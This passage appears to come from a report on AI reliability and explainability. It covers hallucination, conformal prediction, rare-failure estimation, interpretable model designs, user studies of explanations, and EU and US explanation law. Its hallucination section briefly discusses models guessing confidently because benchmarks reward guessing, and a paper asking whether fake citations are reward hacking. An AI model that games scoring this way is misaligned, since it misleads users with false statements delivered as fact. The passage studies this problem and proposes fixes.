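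### Why models make confident errors

Hallucinations are plausible falsehoods that a model states confidently. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining produces them, and that developers then have little reason to remove them because of how they grade models.

The argument about pretraining compares writing a true statement with recognising one. A model that could generate only valid statements could also tell valid statements from invalid ones, so any difficulty in the second task carries over to the first. To turn a language model into a classifier, they count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of possible errors. They test this classifier on an equal mixture of valid statements and errors. If *m* is the share it gets wrong and *V* is the number of valid responses, then

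rate of false statements ≥ 2*m* − *V*/*E* − δ

where δ measures how badly calibrated the model is in one respect.

If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, and texts about birthdays always give a date, the model can do no better than give each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the true date and "I don't know". Since 1/365 is below 1/364, the classifier rejects every date, including the true one. It therefore classifies all the errors correctly and all the valid responses incorrectly, so *m* = ½. With δ = 0, the formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%. The model's true error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

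The model is calibrated in this example. It gives each date a probability of 1/365, but the software has to print one, so the reader sees a definite date. Training text that sometimes includes "I don't know" would not solve the problem, because the model would learn to write it only about as often as it appears in that text.

For arbitrary facts like birthdays, the share that appears only once in the training text is a good estimate of how much the model has never seen. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to be wrong on at least 20% of them. This assumes that the facts follow no pattern, that the model is calibrated, and that the training text contains no errors. The errors in real text would usually raise the model's error rate.

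Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but most benchmarks discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points more on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found only one that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty.

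Their remedy is to state a penalty in the question. If a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, a model that is right with probability *p* gains on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is positive only if *p* is above *t*. For *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, and a guess with a 60% chance of being right loses 0.6 points on average.

On SimpleQA, the consistency check reduced wrong answers for all four models but also lowered their accuracy, so a developer who wanted to top an accuracy ranking would reject it. When Kalai and colleagues stated the scoring rule in the question, the same approach raised all four models' scores at every penalty they tried. When the rule set no penalty, they had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

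This shows that the incentive exists and that a different scoring rule would reverse it, but not how many of today's errors the incentive causes. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that the 2025 analysis names both inability and incentive as causes without separating them experimentally. The 2026 paper compares questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. A model is about equally unable to answer either kind, but an honest answer looks different in each case.

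Some hallucinations also fit the account less well. Models often invent references, even though few references should appear only once in the training text, because authors and publishers mention their work in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks may store such facts less reliably than a database would. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes training on human judgments as another cause, because people tend to prefer answers that agree with them.

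The same paper reports a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid hallucination on every input. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, by Kalai and colleagues, argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. They disagree largely because Xu and colleagues count any departure from the true answer as a hallucination, while Kalai and colleagues count only false statements. A program that answered from a fixed list of facts and otherwise said "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, but it would leave most questions unanswered.

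There is some evidence that the remedy works in training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gave models partial credit for saying "I don't know". Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that, outside tests, users rarely say how sure they want a chatbot to be. A model that abstains correctly when the prompt states the penalty for a wrong answer may still guess when it doesn't.

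### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction doesn't rely on the model's confidence being right. It produces a set or range of answers and guarantees how often that range will contain the true one, a share called the coverage. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe the split version. Suppose that a lender's model predicts how many days late a payment will be, and the lender wants 90% coverage:

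1. The lender trains the model on some of its past cases and keeps 99 others aside for calibration.
2. For each of the 99, it calculates a score, here the difference in days between the prediction and what happened.
3. It sorts the scores and takes the one in position 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90, counting from the smallest. Suppose this is 6 days.
4. For a new payment, it adds and subtracts 6 days. If the model predicts 14 days late, the range is 8 to 20.

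If the new case is of the same kind as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the true delay lies within the range. This guarantee holds however inaccurate the model is, although a worse model gives wider ranges because its errors are larger. With fewer than nine calibration cases, the required position would be beyond the end of the list, and the range would have to be infinite.

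The method also works for a choice among answers. The score can be one minus the probability that the model assigns to the true answer. If the 90th smallest score is 0.8, the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.2. For the tool that gave "will not sell" 0.88 and "will sell" 0.12, the set would contain only "will not sell". If the probabilities were 0.6 and 0.4, the set would contain both answers, so it would be certain to include the correct one but would give the shop manager no information. The method is harder to apply to a chatbot's free text because nobody can list every possible answer.

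### What the guarantee leaves out

The 90% is an average over people. If the ranges are right for 95% of cases among nine-tenths of applicants and for only 45% among the rest, the lender still meets its target:

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.90

Barber and colleagues point out that a doctor's predicted ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25, if they were right often enough for older patients. But a patient wants to know how reliable the range is for someone like her.

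No method can guarantee this for every individual without further assumptions. Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that a method with guaranteed coverage for practically every possible input must give ranges of infinite average length, except for inputs that recur. This is because a finite set of past cases can't rule out completely different outcomes for a new patient's exact combination of age, history and symptoms. The result doesn't apply to the lender's check, because the check has only four possible inputs and the lender could collect 99 calibration cases for each. This may not be possible for letters from applicants, because a given letter may never have occurred before.

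Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker guarantee, 95% coverage for every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. A crude way to get this is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall. Even if all the misses fell on one such group, they would amount to at most 0.5/10, or 5%, of its members. But this makes the ranges much wider, and the calibration set needs at least 199 cases. Barber and colleagues proved that no method with this guarantee can do essentially better than this.

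The results apply to methods that assume nothing about how outcomes depend on inputs. If similar people tend to have similar outcomes, a method with enough data can approach the right coverage for each person. Barber and colleagues also constructed a method that guarantees coverage for a limited list of groups chosen in advance, such as patients whose features are close to a given patient's. A lender could likewise calibrate separately for employees and self-employed people, but it has to think of the distinction first. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) describes the continuing search for useful compromises.

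The guarantee also requires new cases to be like the calibration cases, in the sense that shuffling their order would make no difference. Suppose that 60 of the lender's 99 errors were at most 3 days, and that a recession then doubles all errors. A range of plus or minus 6 days will now cover only about 60% of payments. The lender can't tell this from the prediction or the width of the range, and will find out only as payments come in. Any measured calibration error has the same weakness. A system's ability to recognise inputs it was not designed for, which NIST calls knowledge limits, therefore needs a separate test. This test matters especially for chatbots, because users can ask them anything and developers often replace the model.

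### How far outputs alone can go

None of these methods requires explaining the model, and most don't require access to its parameters. Calibration requires predictions and outcomes, and semantic entropy and stated confidence require only text. Word probabilities come from the model's last layer, but a developer can release them while keeping the parameters secret. The proof behind conformal prediction holds for any algorithm, so it applies to Mistral Large 4 as well as to a linear formula. A large number of interacting parameters therefore doesn't prevent us from measuring a model's average reliability on familiar kinds of cases.

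Evidence from inside a model can still improve the estimate for a single case. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten language models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using questions with and without answers. Before a model wrote anything, they measured how far its highest score for a word that would begin an answer exceeded its highest score for a word that would begin a reply like "I don't know". This margin was higher for a random answerable question than for a random unanswerable one about 81% of the time on average, so the models had some information about which questions they could answer. But the margin also favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable questions.

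They then looked for the parts of each network responsible and found that about 5% mattered in a typical model. Parts that promoted answering tended to act in earlier layers than parts that promoted abstaining, which were often too weak to reverse the outcome. A small classifier trained on these parts' activity chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than the margin did. It also worked on other benchmarks, and the researchers obtained similar gains on models with 27 to 35 billion parameters. The gain may overstate the benefit of internal access, because the classifier was trained on labelled examples while the margin had a fixed cut-off at zero.

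Internal signals can also save computation. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trained simple classifiers to estimate semantic entropy from a model's internal activity, which avoids generating repeated answers for each new question. Both methods still need outcomes or repeated answers for training, and their calibration needs checking like that of any other confidence score. Combined with conformal prediction, a better internal signal could give narrower ranges for easy cases and wider ones for hard cases, but the guarantee would still hold only on average.

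### Failures too rare to observe

Output-based tests are weakest at detecting very rare failures. If a model fails once in 10 million prompts, a million test prompts have about a 90% chance of missing the failure. A million tests without a failure show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about three in a million. A service that handles a billion prompts a day could still have up to 3,000 failures daily.

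Someone who knows the mechanism can sometimes calculate how likely a rare event is without waiting to observe it. In the small network that computes the lender's check, the second unit is above zero only if both records list a loan. Suppose each record lists a loan for 1 applicant in 1,000. If the records were independent, both would list one for 1 applicant in a million. But the two records usually describe the same loan, so the true figure would be far higher, and calculating it also requires knowing how the inputs vary together.

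The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit organisation, has tried to make such estimates for language models. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), by its researchers Wu and Hilton, asks how often a given token will be the model's top choice when prompts come from a specified source. They compared two approaches:

- Importance sampling searches for prompts that make the token more likely, and then corrects for having chosen them on purpose.
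- Quadratic logit decomposition records the network's internal activity on ordinary prompts. It splits each record into a part that favours the token and a remainder, and then combines every such part with every remainder. A thousand prompts thus give a million combinations.

In two sets of results for small models, the methods that search for prompts had average errors of 2.2 to 3.3 on the paper's scale, compared with 3.8 and 4.9 for the recombination method. Always giving the same estimate produced an error of more than 6, so both approaches provided information about events too rare to sample.

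In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) are less positive about the search methods. For tokens with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, they often found no prompt that produced the token, and so estimated its probability as zero. The 2024 comparison had adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. The recombination method avoids zeros, but it treats the two parts of the activity as independent, like the two loan records, and tended to overestimate the rarest events.

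Their own method divides a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For instance, an event with a probability of one in a million can be split into six steps, each with a probability of one in ten. At each step the software keeps the patterns of internal activity that come closest to producing the token, varies them slightly and continues from there. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the method beat the best existing one on networks with one and four layers and roughly tied with it on a two-layer network. When underestimates counted much more, as they might in a safety audit, the recombination method could do better because it tends to overestimate.

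These results begin to answer a question that output testing can't, but the networks are tiny compared with a commercial model. Each estimate covers a single token, while a harmful answer may be hundreds of tokens long and take many forms. The researcher also has to specify in advance the failure and the prompts the model will receive. An estimate based on ordinary users' prompts would not hold for someone searching for the rare prompt that makes the model fail.

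## Building models that can be explained

The methods described so far are all meant to explain a finished model. A lender could instead choose a model that people can read. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that anyone making high-stakes decisions should do this, because a readable model is often as accurate as an opaque one.

### The case from tables of data

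Rudin's claim is strongest for structured data, meaning tables whose columns already represent something understandable, such as income or number of past loans. She writes that neural networks often predict no better on such data than a linear formula or a short list of if-then rules.

One of her examples is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. But reading the models helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data had been generated. Correcting these improved the predictions significantly, and the most accurate models in the end were simple ones.

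Her other main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 facts about each person. Rudin reports that a model with three rules, based only on age and past crimes, is equally accurate. The simpler model also leaves less room for clerical error. If each fact has an independent 1% chance of being entered wrongly, about 73% of COMPAS forms will contain an error.

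COMPAS also shows how explaining an opaque model from outside can go wrong. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear surrogate that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. With a three-rule model, people could read the rules instead of arguing about a surrogate. However, equal accuracy doesn't show that either model is accurate enough for bail decisions.

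Rudin also has a more general argument. A finite dataset usually allows many different models that are about equally accurate, and a large set of models is likely to include a simple one. Take the lender whose past applications never had a loan in the register but not on the form. The original check fits those applications, and so does

*g* = *A* − *B*

which has no interaction at all. It gives 0 when the records agree and 1 when only the form lists a loan. But it gives −1 for the missing combination, which the original check would flag. If all four combinations had occurred, no linear formula would have fitted. The argument is therefore a good reason to look for a simple model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists, or that it will be right about new kinds of cases.

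*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) says that most people who use machine learning don't try to create an interpretable model. Companies also have a financial reason not to, since few customers would pay per prediction for a model that consists of three published rules. Rudin wrote that she had not yet come across a high-stakes decision that required an opaque model, but her experience was in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, where much of the data comes in tables.

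### Additive models with a few pairs

Three rules are sometimes too few. An additive model with pairwise terms can describe more complicated patterns and remain readable:

*f*(*x*) = *c* + Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

Here *c* is a constant. Each *f*ᵢ is a curve showing how one feature affects the output, and each *f*ᵢⱼ is a table or coloured map for two features together. With 30 features there are 435 possible pairs, and the software might keep only the ten that improve the predictions most. A person can then look at every curve and map.

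Such a model can represent the lender's check exactly. The constant is 0.5, the separate curves for *A* and *B* are zero everywhere, and one pair table does the rest:

| | *B* = 0 | *B* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| *A* = 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| *A* = 1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

For the applicant with two yeses, the output is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and anyone can read the effect of changing either record, or both, from the same table. The original formula, *A* + *B* − 2*AB*, is also an additive model with a pair term, but it divides the same output differently among its terms. Software therefore needs a convention for choosing one division, such as making every row and column of a pair table average zero.

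A model with only single and pairwise terms can't represent every pattern. Suppose a check flags an application when an odd number of its three yes/no records are "yes". If all eight combinations are equally common, the best such model gives 0.5 every time. Adding a term for all three records together solves this, but larger combinations soon become too numerous to inspect.

Text is an even worse fit, because the feature at a given position has no fixed meaning. The fifth word may be "never" in one applicant's letter and "bank" in another's. A model could have terms for words instead of positions, but a vocabulary of 100,000 words has about 5 billion pairs, and the terms would still ignore word order. Rudin accepts that interpretability is much harder to define for images, where neural networks have a large advantage in accuracy. But she thinks developers can build in some forms of it without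 losing accuracy.

### Concepts as an intermediate step

A concept bottleneck model first turns an image or text into scores for concepts that people can name, and then predicts the answer from those scores alone. The second step is often linear. For a loan applicant's letter, a network might give "steady job" a score of 0.9 and "existing debt" a score of 0.8. If their weights are 3 and −2, the result is 2.7 − 1.6 = 1.1. A loan officer who sees that the letter mentions no debt can set that score to 0, which raises the result to 2.7.

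Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that choosing the concepts and labelling the training examples takes extensive expertise and work. Developers can use a language model instead of people, but its labels are less certain, so Li and Huai measure that uncertainty and account for it in training. For images, *Coreset Selection via LLM-based Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) describes a design in which a language model proposes the concepts and a model such as CLIP measures how well each one matches the picture. This saves labour but may reproduce CLIP's mistakes, such as classifying an apple with a "phone" label stuck on it as a phone.

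The first step is still an ordinary neural network, and it can hide the interactions that an explanation should show. If the concepts are "the form lists a loan" and "the register lists a loan", a linear second step can't reproduce the lender's check. Adding the concept "the records disagree" makes the second step trivial, but the network then does the whole comparison in the first step, which isn't readable.

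A concept score can also carry information beyond the concept it is named for, which researchers call concept leakage. Suppose a network gives an applicant 0.80 for both "steady job" and "regular income", but raises the second score to 0.81 if she lives in a certain area. If the weights are −50 and +50, the contributions are −40 and +40.5, so her address adds 0.5 to the result. A reader of the explanation would see the correct numbers for job and income but not the effect of her address. Training can produce this pattern whenever the extra information improves predictions. One remedy is to train the second step on the true concept labels, so it can't learn to use information hidden in the network's scores.

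### A language model with named concepts

Researchers have extended the idea from classifying texts to generating them. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) lists several such designs and notes that many depend on an explicit list of concepts or have a single concept stage near the output. Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that Guide Labs released in February 2026, has both features. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) presents it as the first interpretable model that can trace any token it generates to the prompt, to human-understandable concepts and to training data.

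Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes the design. Software labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text with about 33,000 concepts. A language model turns the text into a list of numbers, as usual, and a concept module then splits the list into three parts: a sum of patterns for named concepts, a sum for about 100,000 concepts that the model learned without names, and a remainder. Because the last layer is linear, the score for each possible next token is

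score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

When asked "Should I put all my savings into one stock?", the model wrote that this was not an easy choice. The named concept "Risk and Danger" contributed most to that passage, followed by "Investing and Capital Markets".

The scores always add up exactly, but this is weak evidence that the concepts explain the output. The remainder is whatever the concepts leave over, so the sum would be exact even with randomly chosen concepts. The size of each part is more informative. Named and unnamed concepts together accounted for about 88% of the total, counting positive and negative contributions alike, but that figure doesn't show how much the named ones contributed. People have to work out what the unnamed concepts mean after training, as they do for the internal features of ordinary models. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts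 in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports finding thousands of these concepts, including one for British spelling and one for broken characters.

The model also depends on the remainder, its unexplained channel. When Guide Labs removed it from a test version with between 1 and 2 billion parameters, leaving a strict bottleneck, accuracy fell substantially, from about 36% to 31% on HellaSwag, a benchmark of choosing the best of four continuations of a text. Guessing would give 25%.

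In a small study, people saw words typical of a concept and rated how well different names fitted them. The software's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names that other people had written averaged 3.50. This shows that the names suit the text, but the model might use a concept differently. When a language model rated how well each name matches the tokens that its concept promotes, the average was 3.77 out of 5.

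A concept that really represents risk should make the model write about risk when someone strengthens it. Before the final stage of training, this worked only partly. Guide Labs compared strengthening 72 random concepts with simply asking for each concept in the prompt, and had a language model score the results from 0 to 2:

| Method | Concept present | Quality of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.03 | 1.11 |
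| Asking in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Strengthening the concept | 1.07 | 0.97 |

Strengthening a concept made it appear more in the text but made the writing worse. About a third of less common concepts never became active, however much the researchers strengthened them. Guide Labs then added training in which the model had to respond to such interventions.

A forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, argues that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable without those concepts causally affecting its decisions. This objection is overstated for the last layer, where changing a concept's score changes the output by a known amount. It applies better to the earlier layers, which determine whether a concept such as "Risk and Danger" is active and may activate it for reasons its name doesn't convey. Guide Labs says it doesn't claim that the entire model is understandable.

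All these measurements come from the developer, Guide Labs. Outsiders can run the model, but they can't easily repeat the comparisons between versions trained with and without concepts because the release does not include the training code.

### Forcing most parameters to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the whole computation readable, not only its last step. They trained language models in which most parameters are zero. After every training step, they kept the largest parameters in each layer and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one parameter in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

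The models learned only from Python code. Gao and colleagues tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when every other part of the model was frozen at its average activity. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Disabling only a task's circuit badly damaged performance on that task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

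The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention layer uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where that value determines the closing mark.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the text so far, and a high average indicates a list inside a list, which needs two. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause errors. It did, even with the rest of the network working normally, and very long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability. The explanation passed a demanding test by correctly predicting mistakes on new inputs.

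Later work suggests that the readability extends beyond selected circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero parameters could be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. But it notes that one parameter can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each.

Even these small models can have too many readable parts. The parts of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the network, nine of which matter for the task. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and other parts that the simplified description leaves out have 1,217 more. Explaining each of three circuits took a researcher about a day. Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models to be extremely large, and think some of that behaviour may have no simple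 description. Their circuits also fail a stricter test of faithfulness, in which unimportant parts take values from other texts instead of their own average values.

### The price and the gap

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as ordinary models of similar ability. This is partly because AI chips multiply whole blocks of numbers at once and can't efficiently skip zeros scattered among them. Making a model sparser at a fixed size makes it easier to read but less capable. Making it larger with the same number of nonzero parameters makes it both easier to read and more capable, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. A model with a trillion parameters has more than 10,000 times as many. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable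 systems, and they propose aiming next for the level of GPT-3, a model from 2020.

Steerling loses much less performance by using concepts. The concept module makes up about 4% of its parameters, and Guide Labs reports an average benchmark score within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. The company argues that the loss in performance doesn't grow as models get larger, but its direct comparisons with and without concepts used much smaller models. The full model's error was 2.72, slightly higher than the 2.61 extrapolated from those smaller models.

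Similar-sized open models are much easier to match than frontier systems. During development, Steerling answered about 42% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gives 25%, after a short trial of its data mixture. Guide Labs then used that mixture for 15 times as long. Neither Guide Labs nor Gao and colleagues claim to have matched a frontier model on broad language tasks. Steerling gets closer than the sparse models by leaving most of its computation unexplained.

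Gao and colleagues suggest using sparse models to study existing models. They trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary four-layer model, with links that translate activity between them. When they changed the sparse model's "quote type" signal and translated the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other quotation mark. A second test, on a different task, had a weaker effect. They propose using this method to study narrow but important behaviour, such as deception or refusal. This would take less computation than explaining everything a large model does.

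A lender can also limit the opaque part of its system. It could use a language model only to record whether an applicant's letter mentions a loan, and leave the decision to a rule like *A* + *B* − 2*AB*. Nobody could fully explain how the model read the letter, but a clerk could check the recorded answer against the letter, and the rule would show exactly how that answer affected the decision.

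## Whether people can use the answers and what the law requires

A clerk who can read every rule in a lender's model may still approve the wrong loans. Researchers test whether explanations improve decisions by giving some people a model's prediction with an explanation and others the prediction alone, then comparing the two groups' decisions.

### Two early experiments

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested the kind of readable model that Rudin recommends. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a linear formula. The formula used either two features or eight, and people either saw its parameters or didn't. All versions gave the same predictions for ordinary apartments. In most of the experiments, people first guessed what the formula would predict, then saw its prediction and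 estimated the price themselves.

People who saw the two-feature formula with its parameters were the best at guessing its predictions, but they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw eight features and no parameters. Following the formula more closely could have improved their estimates for ordinary apartments, because people's own estimates were less accurate on average than the formula's.

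Seeing the parameters also made people worse at correcting a large mistake. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who could see this parameter stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't. The difference almost disappeared when a note pointed out the apartment's unusual layout, which suggests that the details of the formula had distracted people from the apartment. People who saw the parameters also corrected mistakes better in an experiment that asked for their own estimate before introducing the formula.

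In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found a weakness in earlier studies that had reported benefits from explanations. In those studies the AI was more accurate than the people, so anything that made people accept more of its answers improved their results. In one study of deceptive reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time.

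Bansal and colleagues therefore chose examples on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beer and books were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test. People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve on showing only the AI's confidence. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

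Accepting wrong answers in this way is called over-reliance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also uses the term for handing a decision to an AI system when that is inappropriate. It describes two kinds of remedy: explaining the system and its reliability, and getting people to consider the evidence for themselves. Asking people for their own estimate before showing them the formula's prediction is an example of the second.

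Bansal and colleagues also tried something close to the contrastive explanations that Miller recommends. In a pilot study, they highlighted the words that supported each of the two possible verdicts on a beer review. This led to less over-reliance than highlighting only the words for the AI's verdict, but people's overall accuracy was lower. In the main study, a version that explained the alternative only when the AI was unsure didn't significantly improve accuracy either.

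### What later studies found

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies from 27 articles. The studies all measured how often people chose correctly in tasks with right and wrong answers. The effects in the table are in standard deviations. For example, if people who see only predictions average 70% correct, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.09 would raise their average to 70.9%.

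| Comparison | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions with explanations, against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Predictions with explanations, against predictions alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, without studies at high risk of bias | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |
| Feature scores, against predictions alone | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Similar examples, against predictions alone | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
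| Counterfactual explanations, against predictions alone | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

The large effect in the first row comes mostly from the predictions. Explanations added little, and studies with weaker methods reported larger benefits. The differences between the three types of explanation were not statistically significant, and the interval for counterfactuals includes both a modest benefit and a modest harm.

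These figures concern people who use a prediction to make a decision. A loan applicant doesn't, so a counterfactual that doesn't make a clerk more accurate could still show the applicant what to change. Haag also excluded studies in which people had to predict the model's output, where the evidence is more favourable. The two-feature formula made its predictions easier to guess, and the language models' own explanations, discussed earlier, helped readers predict the models' answers to related questions.

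The average effect is small, but effects differ between tasks and people. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier studies. Explanations reliably helped people detect deceptive texts, but hardly helped them judge whether a text was positive, because in that task the explanations offered little useful information that people didn't already have. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found that explanations could improve tutoring decisions, particularly those made by novices. Cau and Spano (2025) found that when the AI was wrong and had low confidence, explanations of single predictions reduced over-reliance among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking, but increased it among people who do. A lender therefore can't assume that an explanation that helps one clerk will help another.

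Confidence scores are easier to produce than explanations and often help people as much. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study that found, as Bansal and colleagues did, that explaining individual predictions didn't significantly improve people's performance compared with showing the model's confidence. According to *Perceived System Predictability* (2026), in a study of stock prices explanations made people better at judging whether an output was correct, but people who saw implausible explanations of image classifications underestimated the system's accuracy. A faithful explanation that looks odd could therefore lead a clerk to reject a correct prediction.

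Most new explanation methods probably never get such a test. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a database for papers on explainable AI and found 18,254. Only 253 had titles or abstracts with terms that suggested an evaluation by people, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, reported one. This is probably an undercount, because they didn't check the other 18,001 papers. Nauta and colleagues, whom they cite, surveyed 300 papers from leading conferences and found that one in five had tested their methods with users. The quality of the tests is also a problem. Some consisted only of asking people whether they thought the method was explainable, and 13 of the 128 papers didn't report how many people took part.

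Many explanation systems have had no measurable effect on their users. In *Explainable AI Reloaded*, Ehsan and Riedl (2024) suggest that this is because the systems gave people information they could already guess, couldn't use, or couldn't verify without too much work. Ehsan and Riedl would judge an explanation by what it lets a person do, such as change an input, contest a decision, or learn when to rely on the system. These uses are close to the law's purposes for explanations.

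### The right to an explanation in the European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions that a computer makes without human involvement and that significantly affect someone. Article 15 entitles the person affected to "meaningful information about the logic involved". For years, lawyers disputed whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, because "explanation" appears only in the non-binding preamble.

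*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month. The company relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When the customer asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score and said it had weighted certain data about her equally. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) describes her credit score as good, so the score alone could hardly explain the refusal. An Austrian court found the explanation insufficient, and another Austrian court later asked the Court of Justice what a sufficient explanation would contain.

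According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press summary of its judgment, the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Giving her only the algorithm isn't enough, because it isn't a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. A lender can't meet this duty by publishing a language model's parameters, even though they describe its computation completely.

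Article 15 has no exception for complicated models, and the Court held that the complexity of the operations does not relieve a company of its duty to explain. Trade secrets don't automatically remove that duty either. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal its trade secrets, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

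### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation. When a decision about a person is based on certain high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness, that person can ask whoever used the system to explain its role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

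Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. For loans, it therefore probably extends that right mainly to decisions a loan officer makes with a model's help, since the GDPR's rules are about decisions based solely on automated processing.

The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force in July. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses such as credit scoring. It is less clear when people can rely on Article 86. It is in a different chapter from those duties, which suggests that the August 2026 date still applies. But it covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and the classification rules are in the same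 chapter as the postponed duties. A lender that wants to be safe would prepare now to answer requests under Article 86.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US law requires less detail but has more specific rules for credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the specific principal reasons, such as credit card balances that are too high compared with their limits. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet the lender's internal standards isn't enough.

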